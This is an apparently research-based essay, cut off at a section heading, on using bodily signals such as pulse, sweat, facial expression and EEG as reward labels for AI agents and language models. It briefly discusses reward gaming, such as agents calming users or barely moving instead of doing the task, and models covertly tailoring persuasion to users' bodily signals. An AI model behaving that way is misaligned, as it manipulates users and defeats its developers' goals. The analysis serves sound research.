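In *Measures of emotion*, a 2009 review, the psychologists Iris Mauss and Michael Robinson concluded that researchers cannot treat experience, physiology and behaviour as interchangeable measures of emotion. A developer therefore cannot assume that bodily signals will always match reported feelings. They also found that the measures seem to reflect broad dimensions such as valence and arousal more than named emotions, which gives some support to a developer who wants to know only whether a feeling is positive or negative.

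Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, looked for this agreement in each photograph separately. Fifty-one people viewed 56 photographs for six seconds each while the researchers recorded heart rate, skin conductance and pupil width. After each photograph, participants rated how negative or positive it made them feel and how calm or agitated they were.

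All three signals were related to the ratings to some extent. Pupils widened as people felt more aroused, even after the researchers adjusted for the brightness of the pictures, and most clearly when people felt positive. Skin conductance also rose with felt arousal, but more clearly when people felt negative. Heart rate slowed for unpleasant pictures and sped up for pleasant ones, though in most laboratory studies of fear it speeds up. A developer who treated a fast heartbeat as distress would therefore mistake pleasure for distress in people quietly looking at pictures.

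These are group results, and individuals varied a great deal. Some people's pupils followed felt arousal more closely when they felt negative, the opposite of the group pattern. Skin conductance and pupil width also did not predict each other from picture to picture, although researchers use both to measure arousal.

Cuve and colleagues then combined the ratings and signals in a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions along which many measurements vary together. It found two:

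| | Share of total variance | Contribution from ratings | Contribution from bodily signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 29% | 57% | 43% |
| Dimension 2 | 25% | 1% | 99% |

On dimension 1, bodily signals varied with what people said they felt. On dimension 2, heart rate and skin conductance varied together but had almost no relation to those reports. The researchers think dimension 2 may reflect the orienting response, an automatic reaction to anything new or important. If so, a developer who averaged several bodily signals could end up with a good measure of what catches people's attention.

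This pattern also helps to explain why agreement is weak. Errors in the sensor and in the ratings lower a correlation even when the underlying states match. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal × reliability of rating),

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.47. But independent random errors in separate sensors would not make heart rate and skin conductance vary together. At least part of the disagreement in this experiment therefore comes from bodily reactions that the ratings did not capture. Two rating scales cannot capture everything a person feels, so dimension 2 might still reflect some experience that nobody asked about, such as curiosity.

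The experiment also shows that valence is hard to isolate. Unpleasant pictures tended to be more arousing, so dimension 1 mixed unpleasantness with arousal. Using both dimensions, software sorted new cases into negative, neutral and positive pictures with 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Essentially all of that improvement came from dimension 1, which people's own ratings had helped to define, so a system with only the sensors would probably do worse.

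### What a preference label should record

Suppose that a developer had a perfect sensor for pleasantness. It would still disagree with many of the choices people make. The following examples are invented, but the pattern is familiar:

| Experience | Feeling at the time | Looking back | Considered choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard run | Exhausting | Satisfying | Would do it again |
| Horror film | Frightening and fun | Enjoyable | Would watch another |
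| Accurate criticism of a business plan | Unpleasant | Mixed | Would want to hear it |
| False praise of the same plan | Pleasant | Pleasant until the business fails | Would reject it |

People's choices can differ from what the sum of their feelings would predict. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water became slightly warmer but still painful. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, apparently because they remembered it as less bad. A sensor that added up pain from second to second would have scored the longer trial as worse.

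Whether the training label should have favoured the shorter trial depends on what the label is for, which more accurate sensors cannot settle. If the aim is to reduce suffering, the sum of momentary pain seems the better guide, and the volunteers' memory misled them. But a label meant to respect choices would follow the preference they stated after trying both trials.

Ordinary preference labels are closest to retrospective judgements. A rater reads two answers and judges them moments later, often after instructions to consider accuracy as well as enjoyment. The developer usually hopes that this judgement matches what the rater would choose with more time and information. It might not in the business plan example, since false praise can win a quick comparison. A bodily reading taken as the user reads the criticism would be even further from the considered choice, because the user would not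 yet have had time to check the figures and discover that the criticism was right.

Some evidence suggests that bodily signals reflect comparison as well as immediate pleasure. *Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task* had 51 people gamble for real money and found that both feelings increased frowning. Regret depends on what another choice would have paid, so someone could in principle frown after winning £5 because the other option paid £20. This makes the frown a little more like a preference label, which also compares alternatives, but harder to use as a score for a single reply, because the developer may not know what the user was comparing the reply with.

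### Whether a signal adds anything to a rating

Consumer researchers have tested whether bodily signals correlate with people's choices. Ohira and Hirao (2015), in *Analysis of skin conductance response during evaluation of preferences for cosmetic products*, asked 33 women to choose repeatedly between pairs of products from a set of four. Before the women stated their choice, their skin conductance responses were larger on average for the products they went on to prefer. When the women repeated the task about a year later, their preferences and the pattern of skin responses had largely persisted.

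This is better evidence than a single session would be, although Hirao worked for Shiseido, a cosmetics company. Larger skin responses went with products that people liked, which matters for training because a harm detector would count those responses against a product. The researchers could interpret the responses as signs of liking because they knew the task involved pleasant products and already had the women's choices.

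Sato and colleagues describe two similar results. In one study, skin conductance during grocery shopping was associated with people's feelings and purchases. In another, activity in the smiling muscle predicted purchases better than skin conductance did. But none of these findings shows that adding a sensor improves predictions made from ratings, which a developer would need to show to justify the sensor's cost.

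A bodily signal that predicts choices may add nothing to what ratings already predict. Suppose that ratings correlate at 0.60 with how strongly people favour a product, a bodily signal correlates with it at 0.25, and the ratings and the signal correlate with each other at 0.40. By the formula used earlier for the two facial muscles, ratings explain 36.0% of the variance with or without the signal, because almost everything the signal could contribute is already in the ratings. If the ratings and the signal correlated at only 0.10, the two together would explain 39.6%. The most useful signal for this purpose predicts choices but agrees poorly with ratings, so weak agreement between bodily signals and reports is not always a drawback.

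A developer can test this on choices with the same kind of model that turns preferences into rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(w₁ × difference in ratings + w₂ × difference in signals).

The developer fits the weights w₁ and w₂ on some choices and then predicts others, once with the signal and once without it (w₂ = 0). The predicted choices should come later and cost something, such as which assistant a person keeps paying for. Otherwise, the test may only show that the signal predicts what people are about to say.

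The developer must also separate arousal caused by the reply from arousal caused by the company's reputation. *Analysis of physiological and non-contact signals to evaluate the emotional component* (Laureanti, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) describes a cola tasting designed to make this kind of separation. Twenty-five people tasted two drinks without knowing the brands, chose a favourite, and then did the same with the brands revealed. The researchers hypothesised that knowing the brand would raise arousal regardless of how much people liked the drink. In a comparison of assistants, hiding the company's name would serve the same purpose as the unbranded tasting.

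### Three theories of welfare and one sensor

A signal that tracked a person's feelings and choices perfectly could still miss how well things go for them. How much it would miss depends on what welfare is. For example, an assistant might recommend a savings account with a hidden fee. The user is pleased with the friendly recommendation but gradually loses £3,000 to the fee.

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, would say that the recommendation was harmful if the missing money made the user's life less pleasant, perhaps through a cancelled holiday or worry about rent years later. A sensor worn during the conversation would record only the pleasure of receiving the advice. To measure the harm, a developer would need readings from the years that followed. The developer would also have to estimate how pleasant those years would have been with better advice,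 because no sensor can record that.

On a desire theory, the harm begins as soon as the fee frustrates the user's wish to keep the savings, even if the user never finds out. Whether that wish is satisfied depends on the bank balance, which a heart monitor cannot measure. Many desire theorists also count only the desires that a person would have if well informed. On that view, the false praise for the business plan does not count as a benefit, because it satisfied a wish that the user would not have had after seeing the figures.

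An objective-list theorist might add that the user has lost resources, lost control over an important decision, and come to believe something false. These would be losses even if the user never felt any effect. Critics find it strange that something could be bad for people who neither feel it nor care about it. But a developer can reject a momentary reading as a measure of welfare without choosing among the three theories, because under all of them most of this harm lies outside the moment of the recommendation.

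The theories disagree about cases where only feelings change. Suppose an assistant's tone makes someone feel slightly tense every day but has no other effect. For a hedonist, this is a clear harm, and a good valence sensor could be the best way to detect it. A desire theorist would ask whether the person minds the tension. Bodily signals are therefore more useful for detecting unpleasant experiences than for promoting welfare more broadly.

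### Resting HRV and momentary changes

Heart rate variability (HRV) seems promising as a reward signal because it can predict long-term outcomes. After a heart attack, patients with low HRV are more likely to die over the following years. People with depression also have somewhat lower resting HRV on average. HRV's links with everyday happiness and life satisfaction are weaker and less consistent.

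These are differences between people, usually measured at rest, so they do not imply that a person is better off whenever their own HRV rises. For example, a hard run sharply lowers HRV while it lasts, but regular training tends to raise resting HRV over weeks or months. An assistant rewarded for each momentary rise would learn to discourage the run, even though running might improve resting HRV, the measure that made HRV attractive as a reward.

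Comparisons between people have other problems. HRV falls with age, so a company that scored its users by resting HRV would partly be measuring their age. Illness can lower both HRV and quality of life without either affecting the other. Even if improving someone's life raised their HRV, raising HRV another way, such as through slow breathing, would not necessarily improve their life. A company could reasonably follow a group's average resting HRV over months as one health outcome among several, if it compared users with similar people who did not use the product. But it would get only a few data points per user, far too few to show which of a thousand replies helped.

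### How animal researchers find the sign

Animal welfare scientists cannot ask their subjects how they feel, so they have had to find other ways to judge whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant (its valence). They once relied heavily on stress hormones. But these hormones rise during mating and play as well as fear, so a high level alone does not show that an animal is suffering.

Researchers therefore also measure behavior, such as how hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest, or whether lame chickens eat more of a feed that contains a painkiller. In 2004 the biologist Emma Harding and colleagues trained rats to press a lever when one tone signaled food and not to press it when another signaled an unpleasant noise. They then played tones between the two. Rats kept in unpredictable housing were slower and less likely to respond as if food were coming, much as anxious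 or depressed people tend to expect the worse outcome.

These methods tell whether arousal is positive or negative from behaviour that takes effort or sacrifice, or that reveals an expectation. A developer could similarly check whether users return to a feature, pay to keep it, or make the effort to turn it off. Behaviour can also mislead, since animals and people work for things that harm them. But if people whose palms sweat while using a feature keep coming back to it, the sweating probably isn't a sign of distress, unless the feature is addictive.

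### Harm with and without arousal

Harm and bodily arousal can occur together or separately:

| | Strong bodily arousal | Little bodily arousal |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Threat: someone uses the assistant to send the user a blackmail message | Silent fraud: the assistant recommends an account with a hidden fee |
| **No harm** | Thrill ride: the user enjoys a frightening story | Rest: the user listens to a recipe |

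An arousal sensor doesn't distinguish harmful arousal from enjoyable arousal, and it misses harm that causes no arousal. Suppose that in one month an assistant harms 40 users by threatening or frightening them, overcharges 60 without their noticing, and tells enjoyable horror stories to 400 others. A sensor that detected arousal perfectly would flag 440 people, of whom only 40, or 9%, had been harmed. It would miss 60 of the 100 people who were harmed.

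Adding a good measure of pleasantness would help interpret arousal from the horror stories, because most of the 400 users would be enjoying themselves. It would not reveal the harm to the 60 users who had been overcharged, because they were pleased too. It might even make the problem worse, because the developer could mistake their pleasure for evidence that the advice was good.

The arousal may come later and be attributed to the wrong event. If another assistant reviews the user's accounts a year afterwards and discovers the fee, the user's heart will race and their brow will tense as they read the review. Automatic labelling would then mark the recommendation as pleasant and the review as upsetting, and training on those labels would penalise the honest assistant. To avoid this, the developer would need to know that the review revealed the harm rather than caused it.

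Deliberate ratings also fail in this case, because the user would have given the recommendation five stars before discovering the fee. But the user can revise the rating after learning about the fee, which isn't possible with a pulse recorded a year earlier. For harms that people don't notice when they happen, bank statements, medical results and independent checks of the advice are better evidence than either ratings or pulse.

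### Distress that people deny

The best case for using bodily signals involves people who are distressed but say they are not. An employee may rate the company's assistant highly because a manager can see the ratings. Someone may be ashamed that a joke hurt them, or may not notice that a long conversation has made them tense.

In 1979 the psychologist Daniel Weinberger and colleagues found evidence that bodies and reports can diverge in this way. They asked male students to complete phrases, some with sexual or aggressive content. Among students who had reported little anxiety, those who scored high on a defensiveness questionnaire showed stronger reactions in their heart rate, skin and forehead muscles than those who were not defensive. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the defensive students were more stressed than they admitted, perhaps even to themselves.

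That interpretation is plausible, but the bodily readings alone do not establish it. The defensive students may have been trying harder to give acceptable answers, and effort also raises arousal. The researchers also needed a questionnaire to tell defensive students from calm ones, so the experiment is better evidence for using bodily signals alongside reports than for replacing reports.

A developer could use disagreements between users' signals and their ratings to choose which replies to ask about. If a user says that a reply was fine but frowned and sweated while reading it, the developer could ask again later, in private, with a more specific question. The user might then say that the reply was upsetting, that it was absorbing, or that someone had just walked into the room. This would take more work than automatic labelling, but the developer would have to ask about only a small share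 of replies. To avoid the mistake of the polygraph studies, the developer should also question some users whose signals and ratings agreed.

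## Agents that have been trained on bodily signals

Several research groups have used bodily signals to train machines, including a simulated car, a drawing program, a wheelchair and a virtual spider. Some experiments measured a person's reactions as the machine learned, while others replaced the person with a model trained on earlier recordings.

### A car trained on drivers' pulses

The best-known experiment is *Visceral Machines*, which McDuff and Kapoor presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. Two men and two women, all experienced drivers, each spent about 20 minutes steering a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps, trying to find the exit. An optical sensor on one index finger recorded each driver's pulse. The researchers measured the amplitude, or height, of each pulse wave, rescaled each recording to run from 0 to 1, and treated low values as signs of a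 "fight or flight" response.

They then trained a neural network to predict the amplitude from the driver's view, shrunk to an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image. They trained it on the first three-quarters of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Its root mean square error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. It predicted small pulse waves for views close to walls and in tight turns.

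Random predictions had an error 0.21 higher on average, but always giving the same answer can also beat random predictions. For the first driver, the network's error was 0.189 and the random predictions' error was 0.339. If the random predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, answering 0.5 every time would have given an error of √(0.339² − 1/12), or about 0.178, slightly lower than the network's. If they were instead real readings in shuffled order, the best constant answer would have had an error of about 0.24, and the network did learn something. Which case holds matters because McDuff and Kapoor used the first driver's network, the least accurate of the four, for the driving results they report, though they say the other networks gave similar results.

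The prediction served as the bodily term in the car's reward, weighted by 1 − λ, and the task reward was weighted by λ.

Suppose speeding past a wall earns a task reward of 0.9 with a predicted amplitude of 0.3, and a slower route earns 0.5 with an amplitude of 0.7. With λ at 0.75, speeding scores 0.75 and the slower route 0.55. With λ at 0.25, speeding scores 0.45 and the slower route 0.65, so the agent learns to slow down.

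The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. It chose among a fixed set of steering angles. McDuff and Kapoor gave it three tasks: one rewarded speed, one rewarded distance from the starting point, and one rewarded reaching a goal. A crash lost the agent 10 points and ended the attempt. They trained the agent ten times for each setting and averaged the results.

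On all three tasks, agents trained on a mixture of the two rewards improved faster than agents trained on either reward alone. Intermediate values of λ, such as 0.25, worked best, though the ideal value varied with the task. When λ was very low, the agent avoided crashes by barely moving. McDuff and Kapoor measured caution by the time before a crash, so a car that hardly moves scores very well, and its failure to drive anywhere shows up only in the task reward.

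They also tried fading out the bodily term by setting λ to 1 − 1/N on the Nth attempt, so the term supplied the whole reward on the first attempt, half on the second and about 1% by the 95th. On the speed task, this produced longer crash-free drives than a constant λ of 0.25. The warning signal may therefore be most useful at the start, before the agent has learned anything about driving.

A car doesn't need anyone's pulse to avoid walls, so McDuff and Kapoor also trained an agent with the predicted amplitude replaced by

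1 − e^(−distance to the wall).

This is a useful control because any reward that is positive at every moment encourages an agent to keep going without crashing, and both rewards are positive. The pulse-based agent still earned more task reward and drove for longer. McDuff and Kapoor believe that their network captured more of the situation, such as the danger of turning at high speed. That is plausible, but they tested only one formula for the wall reward. If the distance was in metres, that reward is already 0.95 at three metres, so a fast car would get little warning before a crash. A formula that also included speed might have matched the pulse-based reward.

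The experiment shows that a denser warning signal can speed up learning. But nobody checked that the signal measured fear, let alone welfare. The drivers rated only how stressful the whole task had been (two said "a lot" and two "a little"), so their ratings can't show whether small pulse waves matched frightening moments. Concentrating on a difficult turn might also have made the pulse waves smaller. The recordings came from people who were steering, and a passenger with no control might react differently. No person rode in the trained car, and the network's output depended only on the picture, regardless of what a passenger would have felt.

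### Training on smiles

A reward based on alarm mostly discourages actions. To encourage exploration instead, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward on spontaneous smiles in a follow-up, *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*. Their agent covered more ground, had longer episodes and had fewer collisions than the agents they compared it with. The images it collected also helped other vision software learn faster. However, smiling is not an autonomic response, and these results concern exploration rather than whether anyone was pleased with the agent.

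*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) had already used facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing of, for example, a cat. People then judged the results. Before any training, seven people rated 30 sketches while software scored their expressions through a webcam. Higher ratings went with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and lower ratings with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41), which gave the researchers evidence for which expressions to reward.

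They then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches. One network learned to predict the reactions from a sketch's 128 numbers, and a second learned to change the numbers to improve the predicted reaction. The first network functions as a reward model, although the method is not reinforcement learning.

Jaques and colleagues then ran two blind tests with sketches from the original and retrained programs. In the first, 76 people showed more amusement and less sadness at the retrained program's sketches. The differences were statistically significant but small, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Contentment and concentration also moved in the intended direction, but not significantly. In the second test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the retrained program's in 2,843 of 4,613 choices (62%).

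This study is better evidence about what people want than the driving experiment, because its second test used a measure that the program had not been trained to improve. It doesn't show that faces provide better feedback than ratings, since the researchers did not train another program on ratings for comparison.

They also acknowledged that facial expressions can mislead. People smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own image on the screen, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble. As people saw more sketches, their expressions showed more sadness (a correlation of 0.25) and less concentration (−0.16). If a company always showed its newest sketches last, the rise in sadness would make those sketches look worse than they were. The program also learned to draw cats with large, smiling faces. Viewers may have liked these cats, but they may also have been returning the smile,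 which would be a poor guide to drawing other subjects, such as a rhinoceros.

### Live bodies in the loop

Later experiments let an agent learn while a person's body reacted to it. In *PulseRide*, Zahid, Scott and colleagues (2025) built a motorised wheelchair designed to keep its user moderately active. Powered wheelchairs give people little exercise, and pushing a manual one can injure the shoulders. Every two seconds, the agent chose whether to switch the motors on, using observations that included speed, heart rate and a summary of the ECG. Its reward was highest when heart rate and speed were both within moderate ranges the researchers had measured for that person. If either went too far outside its range, the agent received a penalty and the attempt ended.

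Ten people without disabilities each trained their own agent for 20 minutes, which gave it only 600 decisions to learn from. They then used the wheelchair with and without the agent. On a smooth slate floor, heart rate was in the moderate zone 86% of the time with the agent and 72% without it. On carpet, where the agent had never trained, it was in that zone 73% of the time with the agent and 43% without it. With the agent, people's arm muscles also contracted 42% less often on slate and 25% less often on carpet.

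The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from learning. Any motor reduces pushing, and a simple rule that switched the motors on above a certain heart rate might have worked as well. The wheelchair also could not brake, and Zahid and colleagues suggest that this is why three people spent only 34% to 53% of their time in the moderate zone.

Still, heart rate suits this task unusually well. The designers wanted to control exertion, which heart rate tracks fairly directly, so they did not have to infer an emotion. The target was also a range, so the agent gained nothing by continually raising or lowering heart rate.

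*Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025) describes an agent that used skin conductance to control how frightening a virtual spider was. Exposure therapy treats a phobia by gradually confronting people with what they fear, and a therapist normally decides how much they face. The agent could change one feature of the spider at a time, such as its size, hairiness or closeness, and the features allowed 486 combinations. Software converted the slowly changing level of skin conductance into an anxiety score from 0 to 10. The reward was 1 when the score matched a chosen target and fell towards −1 as the score moved away from it.

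Twenty-two people without a spider phobia met spiders controlled by the agent and, in a separate session, by a set of rules. Each session lasted under five minutes, with a target of 3 for one part and 7 for the other. The participants also rated their distress from 0 to 100. The published squared errors for the higher target convert to these typical errors:

| Measure at the high target | Learning agent | Rules | Reduction in error |
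|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance score (0 to 10) | 2.6 | 4.7 | 45% |
| Reported distress (0 to 100) | 30 | 39 | 24% |

The agent beat the rules on both measures, but its advantage was about half as large on people's reports of how they felt as on skin conductance. This is unsurprising, since the agent was trained on skin conductance. An error of 30 points out of 100 is also large for a system meant to give a therapist precise control. The rules may also have been at a disadvantage because they could change only one randomly chosen feature of the spider at a time. In *Spiders Based on Anxiety* (2024), a longer account of the work, the researchers describe an earlier system whose rules changed all the features together, and explain that they limited their own version partly for safety.

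Even so, this is the clearest test of an autonomic reward on people, because the researchers both measured participants' sweat and asked them how they felt. In questionnaires, participants also rated the agent's spiders as more stressful. The experiment did not test whether anyone became less afraid of spiders.

The spider agent earned reward for raising arousal to 7, while the driving agent lost reward whenever predicted arousal rose. Both make sense, because a therapist wants controlled fear and a driver wants to avoid danger. The designers decided whether arousal should raise or lower the reward based on each system's purpose, and used the bodily signal only to set the amount.

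A bodily signal can also help an agent without being its reward. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that takes over tasks from an overloaded person in a NASA simulation. Its designers favoured letting the agent observe bodily data, such as heart rate and breathing, as well as task data, based on their analysis. If the reward depends only on task performance, the agent can use a fast heartbeat as a clue that the person needs help, but it gains nothing just by slowing the heartbeat.

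### Language models

Developers have mostly given language models bodily data in this second way, as information. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) lists systems that give a model data from wearables so that it can discuss stress, recommend ways to sleep better or discourage excessive phone use. Another system uses skin conductance and mouse movements to decide when to offer help with a survey. A model can adapt its replies to such readings without being trained on them as a reward. *Sensed but Not Told* examines a more worrying use, in which a model adapts its attempts at persuasion to the bodily signals of people who have not been told how it uses those signals.

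No published language model seems to have been trained with heart or sweat signals as its reward. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) gives some idea of what such a model would have to learn from. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues recorded 24 people while they read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. Electrodes on two fingertips measured an average skin conductance of 3.06 microsiemens for chosen answers and 3.05 for rejected ones. People differed from one another by about 2 microsiemens, which is about 200 times the difference between chosen and rejected answers.

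Comparing each person's readings only with that person's other readings might reveal more. Skin conductance also varied slightly more within chosen answers, with an average range of 0.37 microsiemens, against 0.33 for the others. If that small difference is real, people were a little more aroused by the answers they preferred, and a developer who treated arousal as a sign of harm would have penalised the better answers.

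Lopez-Cardona and colleagues collected the data mainly to study eye movements, which are not autonomic. People read preferred and rejected answers differently. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) later took this approach out of the laboratory. They recorded mouse movements, which are also not autonomic, and used webcams to estimate where people were looking. Their dataset covers 1,336 question-and-answer tasks by 59 online workers.

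A reward model using only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred in 55% of cases, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and eye data raised this to 64%. Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight language models. Quality improved by 0.35 on their scale, compared with 0.12 when the predictions came from text alone. The mouse data contributed more than the eye data, especially for long answers, which people have to scroll through. Mouse data therefore gives fairly direct evidence of how far someone read, which sweat does not.

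The 64% figure may be somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all their data before dividing it into training and test sets. The test answers had therefore already influenced the model. The better language models are separate evidence that the method works, though they don't show how much this feature selection inflated its accuracy.

### Signals from the brain

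Other researchers take feedback from the brain with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG records activity in the central nervous system rather than the autonomic nervous system. In *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback*, Agarwal, Xu and colleagues had five people silently watch an agent play three simple grid games. Software searched the recordings for error-related potentials, which are brain signals that occur when a person notices a mistake. The software scored between 0.77 and 0.89, depending on the game, on the accuracy index used for polygraphs, where 0.5 is chance.

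A decoder trained on one game, Catch, scored 0.91 on another, Maze, without retraining. Agarwal and colleagues also collected observers' reactions to a limited number of recorded games, trained a reward model on those reactions, and used the model in place of the observers. This took about 76% fewer reactions than collecting one at every move, and the agent still learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without human feedback.

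*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* applied the idea to a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past obstacles. The bodily part of the arm's reward was 1 minus the estimated probability of an error response in the brain. By the end of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for a detailed reward that engineers had designed by hand. It never succeeded when it was only rewarded for finishing and penalised for collisions. But the brain recordings came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, and software chose which recording to pair with each of the simulated arm's movements. The result therefore does not show that people watching the arm would have objected to the same movements.

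The weight given to the brain signal mattered here, as it did for the car. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a robot arm succeeded 22% of the time without the signal. Success rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5, worse than with no signal. Results varied so much between runs that the best weight is uncertain.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), an optical method, also measures brain activity and not autonomic arousal. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. Software then used the recordings to classify performance as good or bad. Its average F1 score was 0.67 when it had training data from the same people, but only 0.44 to 0.54 on new people, where guessing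 would score 0.50. Calibrating it with a fifth of a new person's data raised the score on new people to between 0.52 and 0.57. The researchers have not yet trained an agent on the signal.

### Why an error response is easier to interpret

Timing is one reason. In an example from Poole and Lee, the error response has a negative peak about 250 milliseconds after the event and a positive one at about 350. Agarwal's agent moved every 1.5 seconds, so the response was over well before the next move. A skin conductance response starts one to four seconds after its cause, so any of two or three moves could have caused it. The fNIRS signal, which tracks blood flow in the brain, has a similar problem because it lags by five to seven seconds.

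An error response also suggests that the observer thought a particular action was wrong in a particular situation, which is almost exactly what a reward for that action has to record. Arousal can be a response to something welcome or unwelcome, so a developer must still work out what caused it and which of the two it was.

The error response can be hard to separate from the P300, another brain response, which peaks at about 300 milliseconds and grows larger when an event is rare or surprising. Poole and Lee warn that such responses overlap in a recording. If an agent seldom makes mistakes, a decoder may partly learn to detect surprise, and then penalise an unexpectedly good move. The error response also reflects only what the observer believes. A beginner watching a chess program sacrifice its queen may see a blunder where an expert sees a forced win. Similarly, someone who trusts an assistant's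 bad financial advice would show no error response to it.

### What the agents were compared with

| Source | Signal | People | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and Kapoor | Finger pulse, predicted from images | 4 | Simulated driving | Task reward alone; distance to wall | Faster learning than with either |
| Jaques and colleagues | Facial expression | 28 | Drawing sketches | Original program | New sketches preferred, 62% to 38% |
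| Zahid and colleagues | Heart rate and ECG | 10 | Assisting a wheelchair user | Manual wheelchair | More time in target zone: 86% against 72% on slate |
| Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues | Skin conductance | 22 | Adjusting a virtual spider | Fixed rules | Closer to high target: error of 2.6 against 4.7 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | EEG | 5 | Grid games | No human feedback | Learning 2.25 times as fast |
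| Santaniello and colleagues | fNIRS | 25 | Judging three agents' performance | Guessing | Near chance on new people; no agent trained |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Skin conductance and gaze | 24 | Choosing chatbot answers | Chosen against rejected answers | Almost equal average skin conductance; no agent trained |
| Chang and colleagues | Mouse and gaze | 59 | Choosing chatbot answers | Reward model using text only | 64% accuracy against 55% |

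Most of these comparisons are with no feedback, a fixed rule or a simpler machine. None is with deliberate feedback given by people for the same length of time, even though deliberate feedback is what a sensor would replace. Chang and colleagues come closest, because their text-only model learned from stated preferences. But their better model also learned from stated preferences, using mouse and eye data to predict them. Jaques and colleagues also needed ratings to find out which expressions to reward.

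The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. One group could train an agent by watching it for 20 minutes while wearing pulse sensors, and another could train a second agent for the same time by pressing a button whenever they disliked what it did. People who had seen neither session could then choose between the two agents. If they preferred the one trained with the button, the sensor might still be worth using for people who can't press a button, or for sessions too long for anyone to keep pressing one.

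## What an agent learns when the signal is its reward

Most of the agents described so far trained briefly, and few could affect the people whose signals they learned from. A commercial assistant would train for much longer, on readings from people reacting to its own replies. Like the taxi rewarded for a calm pulse, it could learn to calm people without doing its job well. The correlation between calm and good performance seen in the original recordings would then weaken or reverse. The amount of damage depends on the kind of error that separates the signal from the goal.

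### Random errors

Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, and let ε be the share of labels that a sensor gets backwards, whatever the answers contain. The share of labels that favour A is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.35, 56% of the labels favour A. As long as ε is below one half, the answer that most people prefer also gets most of the labels, so a reward model with enough data ranks the two answers correctly. But the label errors reduce A's margin above 50% from 20 percentage points to 6, a factor of 0.3. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs 1/0.3², or about 11, times as many labels to detect the margin equally reliably.

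Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same factor by another route. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a version that corrects for flipped labels, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy is of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping the shortfall constant at ε = 0.35 again takes 11 times the data. The two facial muscles that together ranked pairs of moments correctly about 62% of the time would need about 17 times as many labels, if their errors were random. At ε = 0.45 the factor is 100.

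Experiments with ordinary labels are consistent with this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models kept roughly the same accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed, although their confidence in the better answer moved towards one half. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks when half of its training labels were arbitrary, and 0.532 and 0.452, about chance, when all of them were.

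The loss of confidence matters more for a bodily reward than for an ordinary one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-point lead means 88% of people prefer the better answer. If 35% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.35), only 61% will favour that answer, and the reward model will learn a lead of about 0.46. Even an answer that everyone prefers gets only 65% of the labels and a lead of 0.62. Severe harm therefore looks only slightly worse than mild annoyance, which is a problem once the developer adds the bodily score to a task reward. Someone who knows ε can correct for this by calculating the true share of people who prefer the answer, (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε), but finding ε requires comparing the sensor's labels with people's own judgements.

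Random noise also limits how hard it is worth optimising, though less than one might expect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Once K exceeds about ln M, further training mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. They tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of human judges, and it still held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

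Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 25%. By the same rough estimate, if noise makes 300,000 labels only as informative as 27,000 clean ones, the ceiling drops by about 10%. A developer whose sensor made only random errors could tolerate that loss.

### Errors that depend on the content

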